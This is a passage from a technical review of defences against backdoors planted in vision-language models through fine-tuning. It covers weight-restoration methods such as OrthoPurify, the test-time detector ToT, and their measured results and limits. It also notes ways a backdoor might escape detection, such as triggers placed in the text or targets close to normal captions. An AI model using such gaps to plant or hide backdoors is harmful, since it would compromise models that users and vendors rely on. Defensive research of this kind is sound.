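Restoring the whole projector would remove any backdoor that fine-tuning had put in it, but would also undo the useful training. In Qwen3-VL captioning, full restoration reduced the clean score to 68.8, compared with 123.0 to 126.1 across four attacks when PSR restored 30% of the channels. Partial repair also has to cover enough layers. Restoring channels in only one of Qwen3-VL's two groups of projector layers left attack success rates between 31.3% and 97.5%.

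### Removing hijacked directions

Yang and colleagues compare the changes that fine-tuning made to a suspect model with the changes that clean fine-tuning would make. For each of the six attacks on LLaVA-1.5, most of the main directions of change were within 30° of those in a clean model, but one was more than 70° away. Yang and colleagues call such directions hijacked, because the poison appears to have diverted them from the ordinary task. Their method, OrthoPurify, removes these directions from each weight matrix of the projector:

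1. Subtract the original weights $W_0$ from the suspect weights $W$ to get the change $\Delta W$. Find the ten input directions in which this change has the largest effect.
2. Fine-tune a copy of the original model on 64 clean samples for eight steps, and find its ten main directions in the same way.
3. Measure the angles between the two sets. Treat any direction more than 50° from the clean set as hijacked.
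4. Remove the part of $\Delta W$ that acts on the hijacked directions.

If the columns of $D$ are the hijacked directions, each of length 1 and at right angles to the others, the repaired weights are

$$W_{\text{new}}=W-\Delta W\,DD^{\top}.$$

For an input along a hijacked direction $d$, this gives $W_{\text{new}}d=Wd-\Delta W d=W_0d$, so the layer responds as it did before fine-tuning. If an input $x$ is orthogonal to all the hijacked directions, then $D^{\top}x=0$ and $W_{\text{new}}x=Wx$, so the repair does not change the fine-tuned layer's response.

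The copy in step 2 does not have to finish training. After only two steps of clean fine-tuning, it gave almost the same hijacked directions as a fully trained clean model.

OrthoPurify reduced the success rates of all six attacks from between 81.6% and 100% to 0% on both models and both tasks. Each test had 512 images, so a result of zero is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.7%. The choice of directions to remove matters, because removing the same number of random directions in LLaVA captioning left average success rates between 37% and 71%, depending on the attack. *ProjLens* removed the largest components instead, which had little effect on a backdoor that added a sentence to captions. OrthoPurify reduced the success rate of TrojVLM, which also adds a phrase, to 0%.

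Averaged over the attacks, LLaVA's caption score rose from 120.8 to 126.8 after the repair, and its question-answering score fell from 72.2 to 71.3. The largest single loss was again after VLOOD, from 70.2 to 61.4. Qwen3-VL's average question-answering score fell from 84.1 to 83.5.

Qwen3-VL's average caption score was 62.8 before the repair and 62.6 after, but this is weak evidence that the repair preserves useful training. Apart from the damaged VLOOD version, the poisoned models scored 66 to 79 before the repair, and Liu and colleagues measured 68.8 for Qwen3-VL with its original projector. Fine-tuning had apparently added little to the caption score, so a repair that undid all the fine-tuning might have done about as well.

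Yang and colleagues also applied OrthoPurify to four models fine-tuned without any poison. The method found directions to remove in all four, so finding them does not show that a model has a backdoor. LLaVA's question-answering score fell from 71.0 to 66.9, a loss the paper seems to understate by calling it negligible. Its caption score rose from 125.2 to 133.1, which suggests that some of the gains on poisoned models did not come from removing poison either.

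The repair also worked when the attacker had trained all of LLaVA-1.5, not just the projector. It reduced the success rates of the patch attack and TrojVLM from 100% to 0%. It was less complete against BadVision, which poisons only the vision encoder. That attack's success rate fell from 96.9% to 6.8%, while a clean model gave the attacker's result 2.7% of the time.

### Checking answers during use

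For fine-tuning services, Rong and colleagues designed a defence that checks each request after the vendor has deployed the model. Trap on Text (ToT) relies on the fact that a model that has detected an image trigger may give the attacker's answer whatever the question says:

1. Record the model's answer to the user's image and question.
2. Replace every token of the question with a random one, keep the image, and run the model again.
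3. Check whether the two answers share a phrase of a certain minimum length.
4. If they do, compare the model's uncertainty in the two runs, measured by the entropy of its token probabilities. Flag the request if the uncertainty has hardly changed.

An ordinary model should become less certain when the question turns into nonsense. A triggered model may remain just as confident.

The tests used LLaVA-1.5-7B and InternVL2.5-8B on ScienceQA and IconQA, with a patch or a blended image as the trigger and a refusal as the target response. At a 10% poisoning rate, the attack succeeded 91.2% to 100% of the time without the defence and at most 0.3% of the time with it. Accuracy on clean inputs fell by no more than 0.01 percentage points.

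At a 1% poisoning rate, the patch attack succeeded 4.8% of the time with the defence in place. The paper does not give the rate without the defence, so it is unclear how much ToT reduced it. In *BackdoorVLM*, small patches almost always failed at 1% even without a defence.

Both datasets consist of multiple-choice questions, which probably makes detection easier. Models in the BYE study answered the same kinds of question with a single letter, and if they did so here too, a repeated refusal would have been easy to distinguish from a normal answer. Captioning would be a harder test, because an unpoisoned captioning model might describe the picture even when the instruction is nonsense, and ToT could mistake that for a backdoor. A backdoor that depends entirely on a trigger word would probably escape detection, since scrambling the question removes the word.

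The extra run also takes time. *Test-Time Attention Purification for Backdoored Large Vision Language Models* presents CleanSight, another defence that acts during use, which responds to the abnormal way a trigger redistributes the model's attention. In a comparison by Yang and colleagues, CleanSight increased the time per request by 50%. It stopped the patch attack completely, but TrojVLM still succeeded 11.7% of the time. Defences that act during use also leave the backdoor in the weights, so anyone who runs the model without them is exposed.

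### Missing originals and fixed phrases

PSR and OrthoPurify both need trustworthy original weights. A supplier may not reveal which model it started from, or may have started from a private one. A company that can use the model only through an online service cannot inspect or change any weights. If the base model was already compromised, as in INFUSE, restoring the original weights would also restore the backdoor. OrthoPurify would have a similar problem, because a backdoor in $W_0$ does not appear in $\Delta W$. Downloading the base model directly from its developer reduces this risk if the developer's copy is clean.

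Trusted examples are easier to obtain than original weights, and they need not match the task exactly. Yang and colleagues tested OrthoPurify with clean samples from a different photograph collection, with shorter captions, and with question-and-answer pairs instead of captions. The success rates of the patch attack and TrojVLM fell to 0% every time, but ordinary performance was lower than with matching samples. After the patch attack, the caption score was 111.8 to 119.3 with mismatched samples, compared with 125.9 with matching ones.

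The papers on all five main methods (BYE, *BYORn*, PSR, OrthoPurify and ToT) also test attacks meant to evade them and report that the defences mostly still worked, although OrthoPurify needed a stricter setting than its default.

The tests of BYE, PSR, OrthoPurify and ToT mostly used one fixed phrase or sentence as the attacker's answer. Yang and colleagues also trained a model with three different fixed targets, and OrthoPurify reduced the combined success rate from 99.8% to 0%. A fixed phrase unrelated to the picture may change the weights in ways that are unusually easy to distinguish from the effects of ordinary training. Learning to call a red traffic light green, or to describe a small picture in the corner of a photograph, is much closer to normal captioning. The hijacked directions might then lie closer to the clean ones, and a threshold that works for a fixed phrase such as "you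 have been hacked lol" could miss them.
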